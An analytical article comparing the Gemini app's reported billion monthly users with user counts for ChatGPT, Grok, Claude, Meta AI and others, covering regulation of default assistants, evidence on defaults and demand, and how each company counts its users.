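Rivals must also be able to act inside other apps, as Gemini already can. Without this ability, an assistant can explain how to order a taxi, but the user has to order it. Some rivals could already do this partly before the decision. The US Department of Justice noted in 2025 that Perplexity could give instructions to other apps if the phone's owner made it the default assistant. People therefore had to replace Gemini before they could find out how well Perplexity worked.

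Google objected that opening these features to others would put users' privacy and security at risk. The objection has some merit, because an assistant that listens for its name and can press buttons in other apps may hear private conversations, read messages or spend money. A careless or dishonest developer could do serious damage with it. The DMA lets Google take protective measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, if it can justify them. It will be hard to judge safeguards that sound reasonable but burden rivals more than Gemini, such as a long series of warnings shown only to people setting up another company's assistant.

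### Could the orders change Gemini's user numbers?

The US judgment could reduce the number of people who get Gemini by default. If another company outbids Google for the power button on a US phone, its owner is less likely to become a Gemini user without looking for it. But Google can still bid, and it was willing to consider large losses to get Gemini onto Samsung phones. Any change would also be slow, because it would mostly reach people as they bought new phones.

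The European decision leaves Gemini's default position in place. It makes switching more worthwhile for people who want another assistant but don't want to lose the wake word or app control. Some of them will stop using Gemini, and others will use both. Since occasional users still count toward the monthly figure, rivals could take over much of Gemini's daily use before that figure fell.

Google's published figures can't measure either effect because they are worldwide totals, while the orders apply to the United States and the EU. If five million Americans stopped using Gemini because their new phones came with something else, the total would fall by about 0.5%, and Google could still report "1B+".

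It is also hard to tell from the timing whether the orders affected Gemini's growth. Gemini kept growing after the US restrictions were due to begin in February 2026, but it might have grown faster without them. The European decision came less than four weeks before Google announced its billion users, too late to have made much difference to that number. An outsider would need separate figures for the United States and the EU to detect an effect, preferably split by whether people bought their phones before or after the changes.

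## Does a monthly user use Gemini by habit or by choice?

A person can use Gemini every day without having chosen it, for example by setting alarms by voice on a phone that came with it. Someone else can seek out the app, try it once and never return. All four people in this table could be monthly users, depending on what Google counts as use.

| | Looked for Gemini | Found it already on the phone |
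|---|---|---|
| Uses it most days | Installs it on an iPhone and studies with it every evening | Sets an alarm by voice every night |
| Used it once this month | Downloads it to make a picture and loses interest | Holds down the power button to see what happens |

Google has published some evidence about how often people return to the Gemini app, mostly as growth rates. It has published much less about how they came to the app, and its most useful number on that is the count of users on Apple's iOS.

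### How often people return

The court slide with Gemini's early monthly figures also gave daily ones. Schoon reported 9 million daily and 90 million monthly users in October 2024, and 35 million daily and 350 million monthly users in March 2025. Daily users were 10% of monthly users both times.

At that ratio, the average monthly user is active on 2.8 days out of 28. That could mean that nearly everyone used Gemini on two or three days, or that 7% used it every day and the other 93% on only one day.

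Monthly users almost quadrupled between the two dates, and the ratio did not fall. If most of the new users had tried Gemini once and left, the ratio would have fallen, unless existing users had started coming back much more often.

In July 2026 Pichai told investors that the Gemini app's daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users rose about 2.1-fold in that time, from over 450 million to 950 million, so the ratio of daily to monthly users rose about 1.4-fold (3 ÷ 2.1). Because Google rounds its figures, the true increase in the ratio could be from about 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold. Even at the low end, the average monthly user was using the app on more days than a year before.

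The current ratio of daily to monthly users is unknown because Google has published no recent daily count. Rijo found none in Alphabet's October 2026 results. As an illustration, if the ratio was still 10% in July 2025, the app would have had 45 million daily users. Tripling that gives 135 million, or about 14% of the 950 million monthly users in July 2026. A starting ratio of 8% would give about 11%, and 15% would give about 21%.

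An app would have a ratio of 14% if every user opened it exactly once a week. Someone who plans the week's meals with Gemini every Sunday has a firm habit but adds little to the daily count. The same ratio could also come from 11% of users opening the app every day and everyone else opening it once a month.

Google's changes to Android can also affect the ratio. Former Google Assistant users who still set an alarm every night may raise it, while accidental activations lower it.

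### More requests from each user

Requests have grown faster than users. In May 2026 Pichai said that daily requests to the app had risen more than sevenfold in a year, while monthly users had gone from 400 million to over 900 million. Requests per monthly user therefore roughly tripled. Requests per daily user probably more than doubled, although Google's figure for daily-user growth covers a year that ended two months later.

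Much of that growth came in a single quarter. According to Alphabet's *GOOG Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, queries in the app tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025, while monthly users rose only about 40%. Nano Banana, which Google released that quarter, may explain some of the increase in queries, because people often make several requests for one picture, such as a different background or a better likeness.

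The average can also triple while most people's behaviour stays the same. Suppose 100 people each send 30 requests a month. If ten of them go up to 660 each, the average rises from 30 to 93, although the other 90 still send 30. Google has not published how many requests different users send, so the growth could come from a minority who now use Gemini for long pieces of work.

### The 100 million users on iOS

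More than 100 million people use Gemini on iOS, although iPhones come with Apple's assistant, Siri. The Next Web called that figure the strongest in Google's announcement because "those people went and got it".

That is mostly right, though Google can advertise Gemini to iPhone owners in its other products. People may also come to the app because of a free subscription or their employer. In some countries, Chrome for iOS also includes Gemini. If Google counts people who use Gemini in Chrome, some of the 100 million may never have installed the Gemini app.

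Google reported that macOS "power users" prompt Gemini frequently. This is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it seems, because power users are by definition people who use a product a lot. Comparing all Mac users with all Android users would be more informative.

Subtracting the 100 million iOS users from the billion doesn't show that nine in ten Gemini users are on Android, because the remainder includes people who use Gemini only on the website or a computer. If there were 250 million of them, at most 650 million people would use Gemini on Android but not iOS. Android's share could also be above 90%, because some people use Gemini on both systems. If the iOS figure is a weekly count, the monthly number is higher than 100 million. Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* reports that one in ten users are on an Apple device and that installation on Android drove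 most of the adoption, but Google's announcement contains neither statement.

Even if the 90% Android share is correct, it does not show that people used Gemini because it was preset. Most of the world's smartphones run Android, so a popular app can have mostly Android users without any help from Google. Firefox, for example, is not normally the default browser on Android or iOS. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) reports its average daily use from 2022 to 2025, and Android accounted for about 82% of its mobile use in the EU and about 66% in the United States.

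### What happens when a default changes

The best experimental evidence on defaults comes from search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026, first released in January 2025) tested whether people use Google because they prefer it or because it is the default. They recruited American adults who used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge on a computer, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers 1,461 people over two months in 2024. At the start, about 96% used Google and the rest used Microsoft's Bing.

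The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to several groups. They left the control group's search settings alone, and its behaviour hardly changed. The table shows the main results for the other groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
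| Switch bonus | Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose a default | With a $10 offer, 58% switched, and 33% of those who switched chose to stay |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions | 81% accepted, and those who switched still made 46% of their searches on Bing after two months |

Almost everyone stayed with Google when the researchers asked them to choose a search engine. But when the researchers changed the default to Bing and left people alone, Bing kept nearly half the searches of those who had switched. In a survey at the end, 42% of the people in the default-change group who still used Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using it.

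A default can keep people because they don't pay attention to it, but it can also get them to try something they turn out to like. People who took the switch bonus rated Bing higher after two weeks than before. An offer of $1 moved 31% of searches in that group to Bing, so many people had only a mild preference to begin with. From these results, the researchers estimated that about a third of users never pay attention to the setting.

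The default-change result comes from only 136 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The participants were also younger, better educated and better paid than American adults in general, and they had signed up to take surveys for money.

Phones provide similar evidence, though not from an experiment. In March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act began requiring phones to ask people which browser they wanted. Akesson and colleagues compared Firefox's daily use in the 27 EU countries and 43 other countries. They estimate that, from 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on iOS and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the rule.

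The difference between the two systems is probably due to who saw the question. Apple asked existing iPhone owners, while Android mostly asked people setting up a new device. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

The 113% increase is compatible with the 1.2% who chose Bing when asked, because Firefox had few users to start with. It averaged about 870,000 daily users on iOS in the EU over the four years, so it could double its use by attracting a small fraction of iPhone owners. Asking people to choose can therefore greatly increase a small competitor's use while reducing the preset product's use very little.

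### Do these results apply to AI assistants?

Findings about default search engines apply only partly to Gemini. A search typed into a browser's address bar has to go to some search engine, so people who never think about the setting use the default anyway. Phone owners can ignore Gemini even when it is the preset assistant, because they still have to press the power button or say the wake phrase to open it.

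People also combine assistants more than search engines. In the search experiment, only 6.6% of people made more than 10% of their searches on an engine other than their default. By contrast, 17.6% of the 237 people surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used just one AI chat service. They were unusually interested in technology, so the share using just one is probably higher among the general public.

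Someone who does all their serious work in ChatGPT but asks Gemini one question a month because it is on their phone counts as a monthly user of both. Making Gemini the default could therefore add many people to its monthly total while changing little about which assistant they rely on.

The finding about learning may apply to assistants better than the finding about inattention does. Most participants in the search experiment already had a favourite search engine, yet a third of those who accepted money to try another chose to keep using the new one. Many phone owners have never used an AI chatbot, so a preset one may have a better chance of becoming their regular choice. This is speculation, since neither study tested assistants.

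Results from computers may not hold on phones either, because switching could be harder there, as Allcott and colleagues warn. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that changes the default search engine on people's iPhones, but it gives no results yet. An equivalent test for Gemini would preset different assistants on otherwise identical phones and record which ones the owners used a few months later.

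### Distribution or demand?

One view is that the Gemini app's billion monthly users mostly reflect the reach of Google's other products. The Next Web argued that Gemini "rides" on Android, Search, Chrome and Workspace, each of which already had a billion users, whereas people had to seek out ChatGPT. Search probably adds fewer users than the others, because it mostly leads people to AI Mode instead of the app.

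The best evidence for this view is that Google considered taking a large loss to put Gemini on Samsung phones, which would make little sense if Samsung's customers were going to install the app anyway. This shows only that Google expected placement to work, not how many users it gained.

Survey evidence for this view is weaker. Among people who had used a phone's built-in AI assistant, 40% used ChatGPT, 40% used Gemini and 37% used Google Assistant, according to PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*. PYMNTS attributed the similar percentages to distribution. That could explain the figures for the two Google products, but ChatGPT did equally well without being the usual default on Android. OpenAI's deal with Apple may have helped.

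The other view is that the billion monthly users show real demand. The iOS users are good evidence, since Google had no preset place for Gemini on their phones. The growth in requests is probably better evidence, because a button that was already there can't explain why people sent three times as many queries in one quarter. Alphabet also linked the higher engagement it claimed in February 2026 to the launch of its Gemini 3 models. Comscore figures cited by Rijo show that Gemini's share of the prompts Americans send to AI assistants also rose in the first half of 2026.

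Some people also switch away from a default when they clearly prefer something else. Bing is the default in Edge, but just over a quarter of the Edge users in the search experiment already used Google. When the researchers asked Bing users to choose a default, another 14% moved to Google. If people strongly disliked Gemini, making it the default would probably have led many to use it once without tripling its daily users.

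Both views are probably right about different numbers. Someone who uses Gemini once because of its placement can count as a monthly user, so placement probably explains a substantial part of the billion. Daily users and requests are better measures of demand, because they rise only if people keep coming back.

Even those measures have become harder to interpret since Google shut down Assistant, because they may now include voice commands that Assistant used to handle. The growth that Google reported in May and July came before the shutdown, so it is better evidence of demand than similar growth would be now.

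## How do rival AI companies count their users?

OpenAI counts ChatGPT's users by the week. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI, has published a monthly count for xAI's assistant, Grok. It explained that count in far more detail than OpenAI has explained its own, probably because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. Meta and Microsoft have given totals that cover AI in several products. Anthropic had published no user total for its assistant, Claude, as of August 2026.

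### ChatGPT's weekly users

The newest figure for ChatGPT is more than 1.2 billion weekly active users, over 100 million of whom pay. OpenAI gave both numbers at a press briefing on personal AI agents, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed a Bloomberg report on 3 December 2026.

In late February the figure was 900 million. OpenAI's statements in between do not all measure the same thing. In April its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that nearly a billion people a week used ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, according to Telecom Live's *Nearly a billion people now use ChatGPT and Codex weekly*. In one post, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and just over 2 million for Codex, so including Codex would raise the total by only about 0.2%, even if nobody used both.

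OpenAI was vaguer when it first announced a billion users. "Our models now reach more than one billion active users," it wrote on 31 July, in a post that CTV News quotes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit* names the finance chief, Sarah Friar, as the post's author. The quoted sentence doesn't include a time period, and "our models" could cover more than ChatGPT, because other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products.

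A week later, on 6 August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) introduced new statistics on ChatGPT use by country, which it said would help people understand how "more than 1 billion people are putting ChatGPT to work". The post gives no weekly or monthly period for that figure, so SiliconANGLE went beyond what OpenAI wrote when it described the post as announcing a billion weekly users. OODA Loop's *ChatGPT and Gemini both just passed 1 billion users* wrongly says that OpenAI had announced nothing before OpenAI's August post.

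After Google's announcement, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsay McCallum told The Verge that ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users a while earlier and "hit a billion a week in July", as The Next Web reported. So the sentence of 6 August was true of both monthly and weekly users. By the end of that month, OpenAI had published the weekly figure in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a post about advertising in ChatGPT.

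OpenAI raised its count of weekly ChatGPT users to 1.2 billion on 29 September at DevDay, its annual conference for developers. ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) quotes the company referring to its 1.2 billion weekly users. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, repeated the number on 2 November, according to the investment research site Sacra.

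| Date in 2026 | Users | Period | Product | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Over 900 million | Week | ChatGPT | DoNews |
| April | Nearly 1 billion | Week | ChatGPT and Codex | Telecom Live |
| 31 July | Over 1 billion | Not given | "Our models" | CTV News |
| 6 August | Over 1 billion | Not given | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| July, disclosed in August | 1 billion | Week | ChatGPT | The Next Web |
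| 31 August | Over 1 billion | Week | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| 29 September | 1.2 billion | Week | ChatGPT | ПРАЙМ |
| 2 November | 1.2 billion | Week | ChatGPT | Sacra |
| Early December | Over 1.2 billion | Week | ChatGPT | DoNews |

ChatGPT took about five months to add 100 million weekly users and then two or three months to add roughly 200 million more. Faster growth or a broader way of counting users could explain the change, but OpenAI's one-line statements are too brief to show which.

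OpenAI has not published a current monthly total, and McCallum declined to give one. Gizmodo's *Google Gemini Just Hit One Billion Monthly Users in Record Speed* says the number is not publicly known and attributes the earlier figure of one billion monthly users to Sensor Tower, a market research firm. The Next Web dates that milestone to 3 June, but this seems to be the day news outlets reported the estimate. Dunya News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026) says the app reached the milestone in May.

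OpenAI's business figures are also easy to misread, because some are counts of companies and others are counts of people. In February it reported more than 9 million paying business users, and in July more than two million businesses. A Serbian report on DevDay, *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026), gives 2.5 million "business users". This is almost certainly a count of companies, since the number of people would otherwise have fallen sharply since February.

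OpenAI reported more than 50 million individual subscribers in February. The December figure of 100 million paying users may also include people whose employers pay. If it does, the comparable February figure is about 59 million, including 9 million business users, and the number of paying users rose by about 70% rather than doubling.

### OpenAI's rules on accounts and cookies

OpenAI counts signed-in users by their separate logins and signed-out visitors by their browser cookies, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. The best public evidence of this method is a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study that researchers from OpenAI and academic institutions published on 15 September 2025. The researchers acknowledged that the method can count more users than there are people.

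Someone could count as five ChatGPT users in one week by using two accounts, a phone without signing in, and a laptop whose cookies they cleared between two signed-out visits. Counting weekly rather than monthly limits this duplication. If a browser deletes its cookies every night, someone who visits signed out every day can appear as seven users in a week but 30 in a month. A monthly ChatGPT figure based on the same rules would probably contain a larger share of duplicates.

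Nobody outside OpenAI knows how common duplicates are. If the average person appeared 1.1 times in the weekly count, 1.2 billion users would be about 1.09 billion people. At an average of 1.2 times, they would be 1 billion people. Accounts shared by several people would offset some of the duplicates.

Radar Digital found it unclear whether OpenAI still follows all of the footnote's rules, or when it began including signed-out visitors in its public figures. The date matters because, if OpenAI added these visitors between two announcements, the reported growth would include people who were already using ChatGPT. The study distinguished signed-in users from all active users, and put the latter at more than 700 million a week at the end of July 2025. If OpenAI has counted all active users ever since, ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 70% in the following 14 months.

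Google apparently counted only signed-in Gemini users in October 2024. If both companies kept their old rules, OpenAI's total would include signed-out visitors, whom Google's total leaves out.

The rules also concern only who a user is. They don't specify whether someone has to send ChatGPT a message to be counted or just open it. OpenAI's EU figure follows a legal definition, but it covers only people who use ChatGPT to search.

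OpenAI also did not say whether the billion in that post includes accounts that employers and schools manage. Its country statistics leave them out and cover only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. These accounts probably make little difference to the total, as the 9 million paying business users in February equalled about 1% of weekly users.

Duplicates matter more now that OpenAI sells advertising, because someone with three accounts is still one potential customer. Radar Digital reports that the company has cited the 1.2 billion figure to promote its advertising business, which more than 100,000 advertisers had used by 21 October. ChatGPT also shows advertisements only on the Free and Go plans, so no advertiser can reach the whole audience.

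The old footnote drew new attention on 4 December 2026, when people shared it on social media. Radar Digital found no proof that OpenAI had deliberately manipulated its numbers. On the same day, Bloomberg reported that Brockman had told staff to prioritize a measure of expected future revenue, which makes the number of active users less important within the company.

### Grok's users in SpaceX's share filing

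SpaceX published its Grok figures in a Form S-1, which a company files with the SEC, the US markets regulator, before it sells shares to the public. SpaceX listed in June 2026. The filing covers Grok because SpaceX had acquired xAI, which also owned the social network X. The company that runs Grok has since changed its name, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) identifies it as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

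SpaceX reported that about 117 million people used Grok's AI features in the month to 31 March 2026, out of about 550 million monthly active users for Grok and X combined.

The software company Ordway Labs reproduces the definition behind these numbers:

- **Action.** The person has "interacted with" Grok or X at least once.
- **Period.** The count covers the 30 days ending on the date of measurement.
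- **Places.** It includes web browsers and mobile apps.
- **Accounts.** Only people who have registered for an X or Grok account count.
- **Duplicates.** SpaceX uses sign-in records to find people who use both products and tries to count them once.

SpaceX identifies Grok's users by where the requests to its servers come from. It warned that it may miss some duplicates and called its count an estimate.

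Google has published none of these details for the Gemini app's billion users. Still, the definition leaves some cases unclear. "Interacted with" could mean sending a request or just opening a page. Grok is also part of X, where people can mention it in a post to ask it to check a claim. Someone who writes such a post presumably counts as a Grok user, but it is less clear whether someone who accidentally taps a Grok button on another person's post does.

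SpaceX also said in the filing that Grok and X had more than 1.3 billion accounts active in the past year, over twice the monthly total. The yearly figure is higher partly because it includes many people who visit rarely. It also measures accounts, whereas SpaceX describes the monthly figure as an estimate of unique users.

Social Media Today pointed out that the filing's combined total of 550 million monthly users for X and Grok is less than the 600 million X had repeatedly claimed for itself over the previous two years. The gap for X alone must be at least as large, because the combined total includes people who use only Grok. X may have lost users, although the combined total had grown from 520 million in December 2025. X may also have counted more generously in its publicity than SpaceX did in a legal document, where a misleading number can lead to investor lawsuits.

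Social Media Today also divided Grok's 117 million users by the combined total of 550 million and concluded that about 21% of X users use Grok. This treats the combined total as X's user count. If 20 million people used Grok's separate app but never X, X would have 530 million users, of whom 97 million, or about 18%, used Grok.

Of Grok's 117 million monthly users, 1.9 million paid for a Grok plan. Fortune calculated this as 1.6% and compared it with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI's December figures give about 8%. The comparison slightly favors ChatGPT because its percentage is a share of weekly users, who are fewer than monthly users. Another 4.4 million people paid for X's premium plans, some perhaps partly for Grok.

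Investors may not get regular updates on Grok's users. Ordway Labs noted that SpaceX did not include active users in its "key business metrics", the measures it expects to keep reporting. The only such metric SpaceX chose for its AI business is the electrical power its installed AI chips can draw.

### Anthropic's missing total

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the first step towards a filing like SpaceX's. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. OpenAI followed a week later (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*).

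A confidential draft lets the SEC review a company's accounts and descriptions before investors see them, but the company has to publish the document before it sells any shares. If user numbers are important to the company's business, the SEC would expect it to define them, as it does in companies' regular reports. OpenAI would then have a strong reason to explain how it counts weekly users, including how it treats signed-out visitors.

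Anthropic has less reason to publish a user total. About 80% of its business comes from corporate customers, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. Many people use Claude through another company's software. A count of the Claude app's users would miss a programmer who uses Claude inside a code editor but has no Claude account. Still, outside estimates suggest the app is much less popular than its main rivals. EMARKETER expected 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 21.8% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

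### Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot

Meta counts people who use its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger or its own app. In May 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that the assistant had a billion monthly users across the company's apps. Google announced the same number for Gemini more than a year later, but the two companies counted users differently.

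Meta counts people who use Meta AI in a WhatsApp chat, even if they never open the assistant's own app. Google's figure for the Gemini app presumably leaves out people who only use Gemini inside Gmail. To match Meta's method, Google would have to add everyone who uses Gemini inside Gmail, Docs, Chrome and perhaps Search, and count each person once. With AI Overviews included, that total would be at least 2.5 billion.

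According to Ordway Labs, Meta's financial reports count each person who uses any of its main apps once, instead of adding up each app's users, and include only people who are logged in. It would be natural for Meta to count Meta AI's users the same way, so that someone who uses it in both WhatsApp and Instagram counts once.

People may use an assistant less when they come across it in a messaging app. Google estimated that Meta's assistant received over 200 million queries on one day in March 2025, while Gemini received about 140 million. Meta's assistant had a billion monthly users, so it received roughly one query per user every five days. Gemini had 350 million monthly users that month and received about two per user over the same period. The comparison is rough because Meta's user figure came two months later and its query count was Google's estimate.

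In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company's Copilot assistants had more than 150 million monthly users and that 900 million people a month used AI features across Microsoft's products. The Copilot figure covers several products, including the general chatbot and assistants for programmers and health workers.

Neither Microsoft number measures the same thing as Google's count for the Gemini app. The 900 million is closer to a count of users across every Google product with AI in it. The 150 million is more comparable, but it includes users of specialised work tools that have no equivalent in the Gemini app.

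### Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao

China's largest consumer assistants include Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. In January 2026 Alibaba said the Qwen app had passed 100 million monthly users, about two months after its launch. Alibaba was also connecting the app to its shopping and payment services so that people could order food or book travel in a chat. Someone who opens Qwen only to order food could therefore count as a monthly user of the assistant.

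News reports on Doubao's user numbers often rely on QuestMobile, a Chinese research firm, which estimated that the app had about 157 million monthly users in August 2025. Because this is an outside estimate of a single app, it is less directly comparable with Google's own figure than Alibaba's announcement is.

By December 2026, the Meta, Microsoft and Doubao figures were more than a year old, and Qwen's was nearly a year old. They are more useful for understanding what each company counted than for estimating how many people use these assistants now.

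### The main figures compared

This table compares the Gemini app with ChatGPT, Grok and Claude. "Undisclosed" means that the company does not appear to have published the information. For Claude, "undisclosed" is as of August 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini app | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 1.2 billion | "1B+" | About 117 million | Undisclosed |
| Date | Early December 2026 | 28 October 2026 | 31 March 2026 | None |
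| Period | Week | Month, length undisclosed | 30 days | None |
| Products covered | ChatGPT; treatment of work accounts undisclosed | Gemini app; full list undisclosed | Grok's AI features, including those in X | None |
| Qualifying action | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | At least one interaction | None |
| Signed-out users | Included in 2025; current rule undisclosed | Apparently excluded in 2024; current rule undisclosed | Excluded unless registered | None |
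| Duplicates | Possible in 2025; current rule undisclosed | Undisclosed | Partly removed | None |
| Who gave the figure | OpenAI, at a press briefing | Alphabet, in an earnings presentation | SpaceX, in its S-1 | Nobody |

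## How does Gemini's monthly billion compare with ChatGPT's weekly billion?

ChatGPT has more users than the Gemini app. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, and ChatGPT's monthly total must be at least as large. A month later, Alphabet reported "1B+" monthly users for Gemini. To match ChatGPT, Gemini would need at least 1.2 billion, and Google would almost certainly have announced a figure that high.

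The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion weekly users may include duplicates and represent only about a billion people. Even then, ChatGPT would have about as many users in a week as Gemini had in a month, not counting people who use ChatGPT less than once a week.

It is harder to say how far ahead ChatGPT is, because that requires an estimate of its monthly users.

### From weekly to monthly users

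If a product has one billion users in each week of a four-week month, its monthly total could be anywhere from one billion, if the same people return every week, to four billion, if each week's users are completely different people.

How regularly people return determines where the monthly total falls in that range. Suppose a product has 1,000 monthly users, and 600 of them use it every week. The other 400 each use it in only one of the four weeks, with 100 in each week. The weekly count is 700, and the monthly total is 1.43 times as large. If only 500 people use it every week and the other 500 each use it in only one, again spread evenly, the weekly count falls to 625 and the ratio rises to 1.6.

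A short formula covers all such cases. The sum of the four weekly counts includes each person once for every week they were active, so it equals the number of monthly users times their average number of active weeks. Therefore:

Monthly users ÷ weekly users = 4 ÷ average number of active weeks

With 600 regular users the average is 2.8 weeks, and with 500 it is 2.5.

### Google's estimate of ChatGPT's users

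The best figures for ChatGPT's ratio of monthly to weekly users come from the US search case. Google estimated that ChatGPT had about 600 million monthly users in March 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's report on the court hearing. OpenAI had claimed 400 million weekly users early that year, which gives a ratio of 1.5. But ChatGPT was growing fast, and a timeline in PPC Land (2026) puts it at 500 million weekly users by April, which would make the ratio 1.2. Since March falls between these dates, the true ratio was probably between 1.2 and 1.5, if Google's estimate was right.

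One billion weekly users would then mean 1.2 to 1.5 billion monthly users, and the 1.2 billion weekly users of autumn 2026 would mean roughly 1.4 to 1.8 billion. Vladimir Hanzlik, chief content officer of the research firm EMARKETER, also used a ratio of 1.5 monthly users to each weekly user when he compared the products in May 2026, and called it a reasonable proxy.

Google's estimate deserves some suspicion. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users* pointed out that Google probably had an interest in looking small in court. That would also give Google a reason to estimate high for ChatGPT, which would make the ratio too high.

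The ratio may also have changed since 2025, because more than half of ChatGPT's weekly users have joined since spring 2025 and may return more or less often than earlier users. The ratio has fallen if ChatGPT has become a weekly habit for more people, or risen if many of the newcomers use it once or twice a month.

It is unlikely to be close to 1, though. In a March 2026 survey of American adults by the polling company Ipsos (2026), 34% of those who had used an AI service in the past week had done so on only one day. People who use AI this infrequently can easily go a week without it.

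### Why 1.5 doesn't work for Gemini

Dividing Gemini's billion monthly users by 1.5 gives about 670 million weekly users, but this assumes that people return to Gemini as regularly as to ChatGPT. They probably didn't in March 2025, when the average monthly user of Gemini was active on only 2.8 of 28 days. Nobody can be active in more weeks than days, so the average user was active in at most 2.8 of the four weeks, and the ratio of monthly to weekly users was at least 1.43.

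Gemini's ratio of monthly to weekly users would be as low as 1.43 only if nobody used it on more than one day in any week. People tend to use it on days close together, as when someone plans a holiday on a Monday and changes the plan on Tuesday, so the ratio was probably well above 1.43. Even at 1.43, Gemini would have had 245 million weekly users, and ChatGPT, with 400 million or more, would have had at least 1.6 times as many.

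Two American surveys from 2025 allow a rough second check. In a survey by the market research company EMI (2025), 51% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days and 39% had used Gemini. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, 35% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini (*The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, 2025). Dividing the monthly percentages by the weekly ones gives about 1.5 for ChatGPT and 1.6 for Gemini. The surveys used different samples, so neither ratio is reliable on its own, but Gemini's is again higher.

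Gemini's ratio has probably fallen since early 2025, because its daily users have grown faster than its monthly users. Google hasn't given a weekly figure, but a billion monthly users must mean between about 250 million and a billion weekly users. The Next Web argued in August that if Google kept quoting monthly figures while OpenAI quoted weekly ones, "that silence is the answer". This seems fair, since a company with a billion weekly users would want people to know.

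### Has Gemini been catching up?

Growth rates are easier to compare than totals. If people keep using a product as often as before, its weekly and monthly counts grow by the same percentage, so we can compare growth rates without converting weekly users to monthly users.

In May 2026, Hanzlik compared the two apps' growth rates. Gemini had grown 20% in four months, and ChatGPT had grown 12.5% in the four months to February. He concluded that Gemini "might well be on track to displace ChatGPT" as the leading consumer chatbot.

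Later figures don't support that forecast. Gemini went from over 750 million monthly users in early February to over a billion in August, a rise of about a third in six months. ChatGPT went from 900 million weekly users in late February to 1.2 billion in late September, also a rise of a third, in seven months.

The next table shows ChatGPT's weekly users divided by Gemini's monthly users at different times. A steady fall in this ratio would suggest that Gemini was catching up, but the ratio doesn't measure ChatGPT's lead because it compares weekly users with monthly ones. The ChatGPT figures up to February 2026 are from PPC Land's timeline, and the later ones are from OpenAI.

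| Date | ChatGPT, weekly | Gemini, monthly | ChatGPT ÷ Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 300 million | 90 million | 3.3 |
| April–May 2025 | 500 million | 400 million | 1.3 |
| July 2025 | 700 million | 450 million | 1.6 |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 650 million | 1.2 |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 750 million | 1.2 |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | 950 million | 1.1 |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1 billion | 1.2 |

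Gemini made most of its gains on ChatGPT before May 2025. The ratio has risen and fallen since then, and in autumn 2026 it was about the same as a year earlier. If Gemini's users now return more often, it may have gained more on ChatGPT in weekly users than the table shows.

### Sensor Tower's billion

The outside estimate of one billion monthly ChatGPT users in May 2026 is for the mobile app, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). It leaves out people who use ChatGPT only on the web, as Shah noted in *ChatGPT becomes fastest app in history to reach 1 billion monthly users* (2026). If the estimate is right, ChatGPT as a whole must have had more than one billion monthly users.

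The Next Web was wrong to write that Gemini reached a billion monthly users ten weeks after ChatGPT "on the identical measure". Its ChatGPT date comes from this outside estimate for the mobile app, whereas the Gemini figure is Google's own count, which presumably includes the Gemini website.

ChatGPT probably passed a billion monthly users across its app and website much earlier than Gemini did. If its ratio of monthly to weekly users was 1.5, it needed about 670 million weekly users, which it had by the summer of 2025. If the ratio was 1.2, it needed about 830 million, which it reached late that year. These ratios would put Gemini roughly nine to thirteen months behind. This fits an OpenAI spokesperson's statement in August that ChatGPT had passed the mark "some time ago".

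Sensor Tower also publishes a "True Audience" share, based on unique users across mobile apps and the web. ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. If the total is the sum of the chatbots' audiences, people who use several chatbots are counted more than once, so most chatbot users could still have been using ChatGPT. For example, if 80 out of 100 people use ChatGPT, 50 use Gemini and 40 use Claude, the total is 170 and ChatGPT's share is 47%.

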